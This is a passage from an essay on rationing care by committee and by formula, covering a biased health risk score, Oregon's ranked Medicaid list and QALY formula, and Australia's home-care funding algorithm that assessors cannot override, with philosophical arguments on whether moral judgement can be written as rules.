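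The records date from 2013 to 2015, so the figures describe the score as it was then. The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on a national sample of 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Together they tested a version that combined predictions of health and cost. At the same risk scores, this version reduced the number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients from 48,772 to 7,758, or by 84%. In 2024 the federal health department issued a rule requiring health organisations it funds to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination from such tools.

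Both sides can use this study. The bias came from a human choice of target and from how people had treated Black patients, and the software then applied it to everyone. The doctors who decided which patients to enrol corrected only a small part of it, so human review was not much of a remedy. But the researchers could rerun the score on every patient, measure the error and test a replacement. Nobody could have rerun the Seattle committee's decision with the churchgoing removed from the businessman's file. This is an advantage of algorithms, but it helps patients only if someone outside the company gets access to the data and the company is willing to change the target.

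### What the committee could do that a score could not

When the members discussed the aircraft worker, the state official doubted that the man could return to work. The labour leader knew the man's employer and said that it would do everything possible to take back a disabled employee. The committee could consider this information as soon as he mentioned it, whereas a scoring system could have included it only if its designers had thought to ask about employers. This flexibility was also unfair, because a candidate whose employer no member knew would have had no such help.

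The members could also ask whether a new kind of consideration should count. The lawyer asked what they should do if a rich person offered to finance the whole programme in return for a place for one patient. He pointed out that accepting might save many others, but his colleagues would not agree. A scoring form with a box for income could not settle that question, and a designer who added a box for donations would already have decided that they should count.

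The committee also changed its methods. At first the members relied entirely on what each candidate's doctor told them. The state official complained that they were making life-or-death decisions almost by intuition, and they agreed to employ a social worker, a vocational counsellor and a psychiatrist to gather facts directly from the patients. Alexander wondered whether the new staff would bring their own prejudices and end up making the real decisions. An organisation can revise an algorithm too, but people have to notice that it needs revising. The Seattle members noticed that their methods needed revising because they had to make the choices themselves, and several were uneasy about it. The banker did not think he had the right to choose one patient over another.

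The committee members' unease did not make them accountable. The minister said he would explain his reasons to any man he had voted against if they ever met, but the committee's secrecy made such a meeting unlikely. A rejected candidate did not know who had decided, and could not easily show that the committee had misunderstood his case. A published formula would have served him better in that respect, as long as somebody had the authority to correct its result.

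People also do not always use the freedom they have. *Thematic Analysis of the Health Records of a National Sample* looked at American veterans whose doctors had referred them for a kidney transplant. It found that the selection process could be inflexible, and that local clinicians had few opportunities to use their own judgement. Patients and clinicians were often unsure of the reasons for a requirement or a decision, even though people ran the process.

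Dialysis is still scarce in some countries. Groote Schuur, a state hospital in Cape Town, had 148 regular places when *Disparities in dialysis allocation* studied its selection committee between 2008 and 2012. Doctors, nurses, a social worker and the hospital's medical manager based their decisions on what the referring doctor and the social worker told them, including the social worker's assessment of the patient's circumstances. Some of the problems that Alexander saw in Seattle could arise under this process too.

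*Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness* describes how the surrounding province, the Western Cape, tried to limit them. Doctors, ethicists, lawyers, kidney patients and other members of the public helped write guidelines that sort candidates into three levels of priority by medical and social factors. The province cannot afford to keep people on dialysis indefinitely, so the guidelines favour those most likely to do well after a transplant. A committee still assesses each patient, but the method is public, patients can ask for a review, and those who wrote the guidelines can revise the priorities as evidence changes. A computer could do the sorting without changing any of this. A patient who lost her place because she was a poor candidate for a transplant could still object that the province should have funded longer dialysis, and she would know which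 public body to ask.

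## Oregon's formula for ranking treatments

In 1989 the Oregon legislature created a public commission to rank medical treatments from most to least important. Medicaid would then pay for treatments as far down the list as its budget allowed. For its first attempt, in 1990, the commission used a formula that divided each treatment's cost by its expected benefit. Unlike the Seattle committee, which had compared patients in secret, Oregon's commission compared treatments in public, before any particular patient asked for one.

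### Why Oregon made a list

The Oregon Health Services Commission estimated in *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) that about 400,000 Oregonians had no health insurance. Medicaid then covered only people with incomes up to 58% of the federal poverty line, according to *Priority setting in health care*. The state wanted to cover everyone below the poverty line, and planned to pay for this by limiting everyone in the programme to a basic set of services.

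DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the programme, describe the reasoning behind it in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*. A state that is short of money can remove people from Medicaid, or pay doctors so little that they stop seeing Medicaid patients. Oregon's legislators regarded both as forms of rationing. They preferred to keep everyone covered and drop the services at the bottom of a public list.

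The law gave the job of ranking treatments to five doctors, a public health nurse, a social worker and four people representing those who buy and use health care. The legislature would decide how much of the list to fund, but could not change the order. John Kitzhaber, who later became the state's governor, calls this separation a "firewall" in *The Oregon Health Plan*. A legislator who wanted one treatment covered would have to find the money for everything ranked above it.

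The planners had imagined the list as a minimum for all Oregonians, but the state only ever applied it to Medicaid and a related children's programme. The 1989 law also exempted elderly, blind and disabled people, so those who stood to lose services were mostly other poor people already on Medicaid. They would give up some coverage so that uninsured people could get coverage. Choosing who would bear this loss was also a moral decision, and the legislature made it before the commission ranked any treatments.

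### How the 1990 formula worked

The commission paired each condition with a treatment, such as pneumonia with antibiotics, and scored each pair in four steps:

1. Specialists estimated what would happen to patients with the treatment and without it. Most treatments lacked good studies, so the specialists relied on clinical experience.
2. A survey asked 1,001 Oregonians how badly problems such as shortness of breath or hearing loss would affect a person's health. The commission used the answers to place states of health on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health).
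3. The commission took the difference that treatment made on this scale and multiplied it by the number of years the benefit would last.
4. It divided the cost of the treatment by the result, and ranked the treatments with the lowest figures highest.

Written out, the calculation is:

score = cost ÷ (gain in quality of life × years of benefit)

The part in brackets counts quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, or two years in a state of health rated 0.5.

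David Hadorn, a doctor who had advised the commission, published the best-known comparison in 1991 in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association. He compared dental caps for teeth with exposed or nearly exposed pulp with surgery for ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding.

| | Dental cap | Surgery for ectopic pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
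| Cost | $38 | $4,015 |
| Gain in quality of life | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Years of benefit | 4 | 48 |
| QALYs gained | 0.08 × 4 = 0.32 | 0.71 × 48 = 34.08 |
| Cost per QALY | $38 ÷ 0.32 = $118.75 | $4,015 ÷ 34.08 = $117.81 |

The two scores differ by less than 1%, which is too little to mean anything when the inputs are rounded estimates. The price of one operation would buy about 106 dental caps, which together yield about 34 QALYs, the same as the operation.

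Baron and Ubel (2001) report in *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* that surgery for appendicitis ranked in the same part of the list. DiPrete and Coffman recall that treatment for teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking ranked above treatments for very serious conditions. The commissioners, both doctors and non-doctors, found that the ranking conflicted with their judgement and never sent it to the legislature.

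If the money had run out at that point on the list, a woman could have bled to death in a state that was paying to cap teeth. None of the 106 dental patients would have had a complaint comparable to hers. The formula adds their small gains together as though one person received them all, and anyone who accepts this must also accept that enough capped teeth are worth a life. People sometimes accept such trades, as when a town builds a library with money that could have made a dangerous junction safer, but they find it much harder when the trade so plainly leads to one patient's death.

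### Hadorn's diagnosis and Eddy's

Hadorn concluded that the mistake was to rank treatments by cost-effectiveness at all, because doing so ignores what the ethicist Albert Jonsen had named the rule of rescue. This is the felt duty to save an identifiable person from imminent death without first asking whether the money would do more good elsewhere. "We throw a rope to the drowning," Jonsen wrote in 1986, as quoted in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*. Jonsen considered the duty morally important but worried that it could become a compulsion, "more instinctive than rational".

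David Eddy, a doctor who wrote about cost-effectiveness for JAMA, blamed the way Oregon had carried out the exercise. *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter replying to him, summarises his main complaints as wrong costs, vaguely defined states of health and a misapplied method. But it also mentions that he thought the formula left out important values, including the rule of rescue, so he and Hadorn disagreed less than later summaries suggest.

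There is good evidence that the data were poor. In *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, Tengs, Meyer and colleagues compared Oregon's lists with published estimates of what the same treatments cost relative to their benefit. The 1990 list was supposed to be based entirely on cost-effectiveness, but its correlation with the published estimates was −0.08, or practically none. A later list, made without the formula, had a correlation of +0.39.

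The dental figures themselves also look wrong. A gain of 0.32 QALYs is worth about 117 days of healthy life, and few people would die four months early to have a tooth capped. Baron and Ubel describe a survey that may explain such numbers. People rated life with a pea-sized cyst on the hand, which hurts about once a month until the person takes an aspirin, at 92 out of 100. That rating makes the cyst about a twelfth as bad as death, and the eight points lost equal the gain assigned to a dental cap. People seem to exaggerate small departures from full health. If the real gain from a cap were one point instead of eight, its cost per QALY would be $950, and it would rank far below the surgery.

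Better data would not have satisfied Hadorn, though. A treatment that cost $5 and brought a gain of 0.01 for four years would score $125, close to the surgery's score. More accurate measurement changes how many small benefits equal a life, but a formula that adds up benefits will always treat some number of small ones as equal to a life.

Hadorn's explanation also has a difficulty, because Jonsen's rescuers can see the drowning man, while a commission writing a list can't identify next year's patients, whether they will have ectopic pregnancies or bad teeth. One answer is that the commission can foresee that each woman with an ectopic pregnancy will be identifiable when she reaches the hospital. Another is that people were objecting on grounds of severity, since death is much worse than toothache whoever suffers it. Someone who cares about severity will rank a vaccine that prevents ten deaths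 with an operation that saves ten patients, but someone who follows the rule of rescue will rank the vaccine lower if nobody will ever be able to identify the people it saves.

A ranking formula can account for severity through the values it assigns to health gains. Baron and Ubel describe a method that asks people to trade off groups of patients. Someone might rate a condition halfway between death and normal health, so that curing it counts as a gain of 0.5. But the same person might rather save 25 lives than cure 100 people of the condition, which implies a gain of less than 0.25. Using values from these trade-offs gives minor conditions less weight without changing the formula's arithmetic.

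Baron and Ubel suspected that part of the trouble was psychological. They asked 70 online volunteers to rate 16 treatments with the costs shown, ranked the treatments by each person's own ratings, and invited each person to correct the ranking. Forty-seven people wanted changes, and they tended to move up treatments that were expensive or brought a large benefit. Baron and Ubel suggest that people looking at a finished list concentrate on benefit and neglect cost. The tendency was weak, with correlations of about 0.1, so it can hardly account for the whole reaction in Oregon. The experiment also doesn't show whether the ratings or the corrections were mistaken. The volunteers may have forgotten about cost when correcting the list, or they may have noticed something they had missed when rating the treatments.

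### Seventeen categories and moves by hand

The commissioners started again, using what Oregonians had told them at a dozen public hearings and about 50 community meetings. They sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories. The first category was treatments that prevent death from an acute condition and lead to full recovery, a description that fits surgery for ectopic pregnancy. Maternity care was second, preventive care for children fourth, comfort care seventh and infertility treatment fifteenth. Treatments that bring little or no improvement came last. Effectiveness and cost affected only the order within each category.

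Finally, the commissioners moved individual treatments up or down "by hand" wherever the result still seemed wrong. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013), over 70% of lines needed such adjustment under this method.

Oregon's eleven commissioners moved most of the lines on their list to where they thought each belonged, which was rather like the Seattle committee's reliance on its members' judgement. But the commissioners held hearings, published their list and signed a report that explained their method. They also ranked treatments without knowing which patients would need them, so a patient's church attendance or marriage could not influence them. An outsider still could not work out why a given treatment had moved 40 places, because the commissioners had not used stated weights to move it.

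### The federal rejection

Oregon needed a waiver, federal permission to depart from the usual Medicaid rules, but the federal health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused it on 3 August 1992. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) reproduces the decision. Federal officials found considerable evidence that the list was based on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than another person's, which would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act.

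They objected mainly to the telephone survey. People without a disability consistently underrate the quality of life of people who have one, and the commission had noted in its own report that respondents who had experienced a problem thought it less severe than those who had not. Oregon replied that the survey had only a limited effect on the final list. The officials countered with the state's own analysis, in which replacing every survey value with 0.5 moved more than 120 treatments by at least 30 places, and one by 161.

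The officials also objected to how Oregon ranked particular treatments. The state would have paid for a liver transplant for most patients with cirrhosis (line 366) but not for those whose cirrhosis came from alcohol (line 690). The officials treated alcoholism as a disability and could find no medical reason for the difference. In the surveys about kidney patients, people faced much the same question about Patient B, and most members of the public gave the organ to someone else. The officials suggested covering patients with alcoholic cirrhosis if they had enough social support to help them through rehabilitation, a compromise Medicare already used.

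Disability can lower the score of even a life-saving treatment. Suppose two operations each cost $9,000 and each give 20 more years to a patient who would otherwise die. The first restores the patient to 0.9 on the scale. The second leaves the patient using a wheelchair, which survey respondents rate at 0.6. The first operation yields 18 QALYs at $500 each, and the second yields 12 at $750 each, so the second ranks lower. If the commission then asked people who use wheelchairs, and they gave a rating of 0.8, the second operation's cost would fall to about $563 per QALY, but it would still rank lower. A better survey removes the prejudice from the rating, but some people would object to using even an accurate rating to decide whose life to save.

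Yet a formula that left out quality of life would assign no value to a treatment that relieves pain or restores movement without lengthening life, and disabled people need many such treatments. DiPrete and Coffman say the federal position allowed only two factors, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. The letter was less strict than that, since it allowed any factor that neither took disability into account nor had a particular tendency to exclude disabled people. Still, the commission had to remove the survey data.

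According to DiPrete and Coffman, the commissioners then relied more on their "subjective collective judgment", which brought many of the values from the survey and the public meetings back into the list. Federal officials had been able to challenge the survey because anyone could replace its numbers with 0.5 and see the effect, but nobody could test a commissioner's memory of a public meeting that way. The objection to the survey was serious, but addressing it made any remaining bias harder to find.

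Federal officials approved a revised plan, and Oregon began using the list in 1994. The argument over disability continued, and in 2024 Terdal, a volunteer patient advocate, thanked an Oregon legislative committee for supporting a bill to ban QALYs from the ranking.

### A formula with its weights on show

The commission brought back a formula in 2006, and the state put it into use in 2008. It contains two sets of value weights. Each treatment belongs to one of nine categories, and each category has a number:

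| Category | Weight |
|---|---|
| Maternity and newborn care | 100 |
| Prevention and early detection | 95 |
| Managing chronic disease | 75 |
| Reproductive services such as contraception | 70 |
| Comfort care | 65 |
| Treating fatal conditions | 40 |
| Treating non-fatal conditions | 20 |
| Conditions that get better by themselves | 5 |
| Care that makes little difference | 1 |

The commissioners then award up to 10 points for the effect on a patient's healthy life, and up to five each for suffering, effects on other people, the vulnerability of those affected and, in two categories, preventing complications. The score is the category weight × the sum of these points × effectiveness (0 to 5) × the share of patients who need medical care. Cost, which was half of the 1990 formula, only breaks ties.

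The Oregon Health Authority, which runs the programme, gives schizophrenia as an example. Treatment for it scores 75 × (8 + 4 + 4 + 0) × 3 × 1 = 3,600. Treatment for a mild sprain scores 5 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) × 2 × 0.1 = 2. A hypothetical fatal illness with a perfect cure might get full marks for healthy life, suffering, effectiveness and need, and zero for the other criteria. It would then score 40 × (10 + 5) × 5 × 1 = 3,000, below schizophrenia. If fatal conditions had the same weight as schizophrenia, 75 instead of 40, the illness would score 5,625 and rank above it.

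Changing that one weight reverses the order, so the people who design the formula, rather than those who decide individual cases, now judge how much rescue should count against long-term care. In 1991 treatments that prevented death came first. By 2006 the commissioners preferred to keep people from reaching a crisis, and they gave contraception more weight than curing fatal disease. The change in order had almost no effect on what Medicaid paid for, because the funding line was so far down the list.

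The commissioners needed to move fewer than 5% of the lines by hand under the new formula. That does not make it more objective than the old method, since they may have chosen weights that gave the answers they wanted. But their preferences are easier to examine because the weights are published. Anyone can see that vulnerability can earn as many points as suffering, change one of the numbers and recalculate the list. DiPrete and Coffman explain why prevention gained importance, but not why fatal conditions should get a weight of 40 rather than 50.

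### What the list achieved, and what ends in January 2027

The list excluded less care than either side expected. The Incidental Economist's *Blindly applying cost effectiveness to coverage decisions is dumb* cites research by Oberlander and colleagues, who found that Oregon left out very few services, covered more than it had before and saved about 2%. Much expensive care ranked high, and the programme always paid for diagnosis.

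The legislature also could not use the list as it had intended. DiPrete and Coffman report that federal officials were reluctant to let the state cut services when revenue fell, so the state instead cut eligibility and payments, the two methods the list was supposed to replace. The number of people covered through the expansion fell from a high of 120,000 in 1995 to 18,000 in 2008, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List Overview*. The funding line has not moved since 2012.

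In 2026 the list had 641 lines, and Medicaid generally covered the first 470. The federal government requires the state to give up this cutoff, known as the funding line, by 1 January 2027, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Phase-out Plan for the Waiver Authority Related to the Prioritized List* (2026). The list will survive as guidance on which treatments are medically necessary for which conditions. A bill to remove it from state law failed in February 2026, Willamette Week reported in *Bill to Alter Oregon Health Plan “Is Dead,” Sponsor Says* (2026), and the agency said it would make the required changes through its own rules. The agency promises in its *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project* that nobody will lose a service, and that Medicaid will start to cover necessary treatment for conditions such as fibromyalgia and tension headaches. It expects the additions to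 raise its payments to health plans by about 0.7%.

For a patient with fibromyalgia this is plainly an improvement. But the old system was unusually open about why it refused care. Some treatments below the line met the state's own definition of medical necessity, and Medicaid refused them because the legislature had not funded them. Patients could see that the legislature was responsible. From 2027 Medicaid must base any refusal of a service in a covered category on medical necessity, which sounds like a medical finding about the patient. If money runs short, officials may be tempted to narrow what counts as necessary, and patients would find it harder to recognise that as a spending decision. The commission will still review the evidence in public, which offers some protection.

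Money is already short, and KLCC's *Oregon eyes $421 million in Medicaid cuts* (2026) describes how Governor Tina Kotek asked a panel of 18 people for ways to close the gap. She told them to avoid taking away people's coverage and not to propose cuts to long-term services for people with disabilities. The panel met in private every two weeks for six months and gave her more than 40 options, but did not agree on which to choose. Her instructions set priorities, as the weights in the 2006 formula do, but Oregonians who wanted to know how the panel compared cuts had to rely on meeting notes that journalists obtained through a public records request.

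## Australia's home-care algorithm that assessors cannot override

Since November 2025, an algorithm has set how much the Australian government will pay for each applicant's care under a national programme called Support at Home. An assessor visits older Australians at home, interviews them and enters their answers in a computer. Assessors cannot change an amount they think is wrong, whereas Oregon's commissioners could move a treatment up or down their list when its place seemed wrong.

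The case has led to two public inquiries. It also provides a practical setting for the old philosophical argument that nobody can write morality down completely as rules.

### How the algorithm sets the funding

The assessor completes a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool, which covers physical, cognitive and social needs. It includes 11 established clinical tests for things such as memory, mobility and incontinence, and the assessor uses the ones that apply. One algorithm then places the person at one of eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. Another sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, an error of one level changes a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

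Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the funding algorithm: what the person can do, how well her current help meets her needs, and any "compounding factors" that make her care more complex than that of people with similar abilities and help. The government's Aged Care Rules spell out the first two layers. The third uses regression equations, which are formulas whose weights come from a statistical analysis of data. An official noted in October 2025 that the rules do not specify these equations. The tool therefore combines a written scoring rule with something closer to a trained model.

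If the hypothetical mother with early dementia applied in Australia, the algorithm would presumably treat some of her needs as already met because her daughter meets them. The algorithm's designers would then have decided, before any assessor arrived, how much the government may rely on the daughter.

### What assessors may and may not change

The software has an override button. At the end of October 2025, just before the programme began, the department prepared messages telling assessors not to use it to change anyone's ongoing level of home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. They could still use it to recommend short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, or a place in a nursing home. The department also planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessors' employers.

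An assessor who thinks level 3 is too little for the mother can therefore recommend a nursing home but not level 4, even though the programme is meant to help people stay at home. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the assessment tool among the factors that may be undermining that aim, along with long waits, higher prices and the charges older people pay.

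Officials justified the instruction by saying that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets the criteria for each level and does not allow a different one to be approved. An official called an assessment delegate formally decides the level, but the delegate has no discretion if they may approve only the level the algorithm produces.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing also drafted answers to questions it expected from assessors. One question was how anyone would know that the algorithm was right, given that the department was removing assessors' "ability to exercise clinical judgement". The drafted answer was that the department had built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments, and that assessors would still use clinical judgement when completing the questionnaire. Another question was whether there would be overrides for First Nations people. The drafted answer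 was no, although assessors should consider using culturally appropriate tests.

### The government's case for consistency

The department argues that people with similar characteristics and needs should receive the same funding. If assessors could adjust the level, two people with the same needs might receive different amounts because one had a more generous assessor. The pathologists and kidney experiments described earlier show how much conscientious people can differ. Several outside organisations carry out the assessments under contract, so funding might also depend on which organisation served a person's district.

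The department points out that money for aged care is limited. An assessor who raises one person's level of support may be using money that would have helped someone further down the queue. About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. By the end of June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were waiting for the level they had been promised, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

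Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* says such systems appeal because they promise to replace fallible human judgement with something more consistent, efficient and fair. The algorithm can deliver part of this by giving the same funding level to any two people with the same answers, which no group of assessors could guarantee. But two assessors might record different answers for the same woman if one rated her memory after a good morning and the other after a bad night, and the algorithm would then give her different amounts of money.

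The argument from scarcity also depends on what is scarce. Rebekha Sharkie, a member of parliament, said the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, blamed care providers for meeting demand more slowly than expected. If he is right, the shortage was of carers' hours rather than money. Raising one woman's level might still take hours from somebody else, but refusing to raise it would not necessarily help anyone in the queue.

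### What the trial assessments can support

The department collected 22,002 assessments in a trial that began in April 2023 and was planned to last three months. It then asked Taylor Fry, a consultancy, whether the data were fit for purpose. Taylor Fry's answer mainly concerned a system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25 without determining anyone's funding. The consultants did not review the department's modelling. They said their scope did not include examining whether the system would work well enough without a human decision-maker, and that it would be prudent to run such a system for a time before any funding depended on it.

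The data on the 22,002 participants also had gaps. Fewer than 3% completed the test for incontinence, and fewer than 3% completed the one for depression. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most participants did not meet the criteria for taking them. The gap in the cognitive tests is more troubling, because without those results a statistical analysis can show little about how memory loss changes the care people need. Very few people took the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors of their importance. The department has since said that it also used more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25 to revise the algorithm, and these may have filled the gap.

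The Hindustan Times article also raises an objection that a larger sample would not answer. It argues that the best way to develop such a tool is to assess many people, find out what care they need, and then check whether those who received it did well. No public evidence shows that anyone did this. Instead, experts looked at answers from assessments and estimated how much support each person would need. An algorithm built on those estimates can at best apply the experts' opinion more consistently than the experts would. It cannot show whether that opinion was right, and the article warns that the algorithm may give people less support than the experts would have given. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had been turned into a prescriptive algorithm.

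According to the same article, each of the 11 tests has its own error rate, and the errors compound. If each test were right 95% of the time and the errors were unrelated, all 11 would be right only about 57% of the time (0.95^11), and three tests would all be right about 86% of the time. The 57% figure overstates the danger, because an assessor rarely needs every test and a small error in one may not change the funding level. This is a reason to measure the error in the final funding level, which is the error that affects the applicant.

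### Why reviews cannot measure the errors

An applicant who disagrees with her level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. Hindustan Times reported that by April 2026 about 800 people had asked for a review, and requests to the Older Persons Advocacy Network for information and advocacy had risen by 50%. At the 2024–25 rate of about 200,000 assessments a year, 800 requests in five months would mean that roughly 1% of people assessed asked for a review.

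The other 99% did not necessarily receive the right level. Applicants often do not know how their answers led to the result, and challenging it can be slow and stressful. Someone with dementia and no relative to help may not be able to challenge it at all, and someone who received too much has no reason to complain.

The share of reviews that change a decision would not be an error rate either. Suppose 300 of the 800 reviews, or 37.5%, led to a different level. People who ask for a review usually have some reason to think the result is wrong, so the share of wrong results among everyone else could be much lower. But the figure could also leave out many mistakes. If the reviewer has to follow the same criteria as the delegate, he can correct a memory score that the assessor entered wrongly, but he can't help a woman whose answers are all correct and whose funding is still plainly too low,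 because the rules require that funding. Her level would stay the same, and she would appear in the statistics as someone the algorithm had assessed correctly.

### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry in April 2026. The Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners welcomed it in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and asked for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. But MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, which gradually takes away the use of the muscles, warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry into complaints could miss the central problem, the algorithm itself.

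The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October 2026. His main finding, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), was that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The law gave assessors no power to replace a result, even one they considered clinically inappropriate. Anderson also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that wrongly calculated people's welfare debts. The commission had called for plain explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the rules and algorithms, as well as a body to audit automated decisions.

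Other findings weaken the department's case for consistency. The department had not checked that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, although the algorithm depends entirely on what they enter. The trials and consultations the department cited to support the tool covered earlier versions of it and earlier legislation. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes Anderson's conclusion that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent".

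He called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was not a black box model and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a relative who cannot see an equation cannot check it, however simple it is. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results.

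The inquiry did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, so MND Australia's fear was partly justified. Anderson said that many outcomes were inappropriate, but he had no measured rate for applicants in general. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one complaint in the report, from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs. The system gave her a wait of ten to eleven months.

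An override can be worth having even if errors are rare. At 200,000 assessments a year, an algorithm that was right 99% of the time, which nobody has shown this one to be, would still give about 2,000 people a year the wrong result. Assessors will have met all of these people and will sometimes have noticed the mistake.

### The government's response and the Senate's

Anderson recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. In July the government had announced that assessors could refer mistaken decisions to the department, but Anderson doubted this would be enough. In October the government announced a further review process for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open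 in January 2027. It has also ordered an independent review of both algorithms and promised to publish the results in the first half of 2027. Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, accepted that the system "isn't always getting it right".

A Senate committee chaired by a Greens senator published an interim report with 19 recommendations in November 2026. The committee wants the government to change the law immediately so that people can intervene during assessments. According to Head Topics, senators argued that the two algorithms often underestimate what people need. The opposition's Anne Ruston took the report as support for her party's view that algorithms should never have the final say. Senators from the governing Labor party declined to comment on the recommendations before the final report, and the committee extended its inquiry to November 2027.

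Under the government's process, an official reads the file and corrects mistakes after the assessor has left, while the committee's proposal would let the assessor who saw the burnt pan on the mother's stove act on it that day. The delay matters a great deal because people this old and ill may die before a correction arrives. Figures from earlier in 2026 showed that more than 6,400 people had died while waiting for their Support at Home funding, though many would have died even if they had received it.

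### Whether anyone could write the missing rule

The department could add a rule for each embarrassing case. If the formula gives too little to people with neurological diseases that progress quickly, for example, the department could add a factor for them. Three philosophers give reasons to think that it would never finish adding rules.

In the fifth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that laws have to be general, but human affairs vary so much that on some matters even a careful lawmaker can't write a general rule that is right for every case. When a case arises that the law covers badly, a judge should decide it as the lawmaker would have done if he had known about it. Aristotle calls this correction equity, and compares it to the flexible lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of a stone.

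He thinks the law gets most cases right, so his argument supports making exceptions rather than returning to letting assessors choose every level. The government's planned route for exceptional circumstances fits this model if the person who hears the case has the power to depart from the formula.

John McDowell makes a stronger claim in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He argues that however carefully someone wrote down rules for what a good person would do, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically was plainly wrong. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add two. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, sincerely believing that he is doing the same thing as before. The teacher can explain the rule with another rule, but the pupil could misunderstand that one too. People who continue the series correctly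 rely on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing, which no further rule can replace.

The questionnaire requires assessors to use this sense constantly. The mother can make soup, but twice this winter she forgot that she had lit the stove. An assessor who has to record whether she can prepare a meal must decide what "can" means for someone like her. A longer definition would help with the stove but leave something else unclear, such as whether she can prepare a meal if she will only eat toast. The Australian system therefore still lets assessors use judgement that nobody can write down when they choose each answer, but does not let them use it to change the total.

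Jonathan Dancy argues in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that reasons do not have fixed weights. A fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him, but not if it turns out that he stole it from a library. Similarly, a daughter at home is usually a reason for fewer paid hours of care, but her constant presence may be a reason for more if she is close to collapse or her mother has become frightened of her.

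### Longer rules, learned models and favouritism

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that Dancy's examples are compatible with rules. If a daughter's presence counts one way when she is well and another when she is exhausted, a rule can include both conditions. The Australian algorithm's compounding factors might already work somewhat like this. Dancy can answer that the list of conditions may have no end, and the philosophical dispute is partly about whether it does. Even if a complete list is possible, the department's list will be incomplete when a particular woman applies, and she needs somebody who can deal with what the designers left out.

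Another reply is that a machine need not follow written rules. Parents usually teach children what kindness is by pointing to examples rather than giving a definition, and a model can also be trained on examples. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people could not learn to use moral words from a limited number of cases unless the cases had some pattern in common. If there is such a pattern, a model might find it even though nobody could state it.

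This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the limits of written rules exclude every machine, but it helps the department less. Exceptional cases are by definition rare in the data, and a model trained on few cases like the mother's might handle hers no better than the formula does. Someone would also have to judge whether the model had continued the pattern correctly or gone wrong like Wittgenstein's pupil, and the only available test is what thoughtful people say about the new case. A language model would also make the Ombudsman's complaint about secrecy harder to answer, because the department could not publish a rule for a daughter to check.

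The most practical objection to an override is that it would let favouritism back in. A daughter who writes well and knows the right clinical words may persuade an assessor, while an equally tired daughter who speaks little English may not. Assessors may be more generous to people who remind them of their own parents. Families would ask for increases far more often than reductions, so spending would rise, and the increases would tend to go to people who were good at asking. Anderson's proposed test adds to the difficulty, because two assessors can honestly disagree about what is in a woman's "best interests".

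These drawbacks are real, but the department can limit them without forbidding every change. When an assessor uses the override button now, the software asks for a reason, and the department planned to monitor how often assessors use it. The department could let assessors change a person's level on the same terms, publish how many changes each organisation makes, and ask a second assessor to visit a random sample of the people affected. If one organisation raised levels five times as often as its neighbours, somebody could find out why. The designers could also use the written reasons to see where the formula fails. Assessors who see such failures now have to accept them, and the department loses most of what they know about them.

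### How the courts responded in Arkansas

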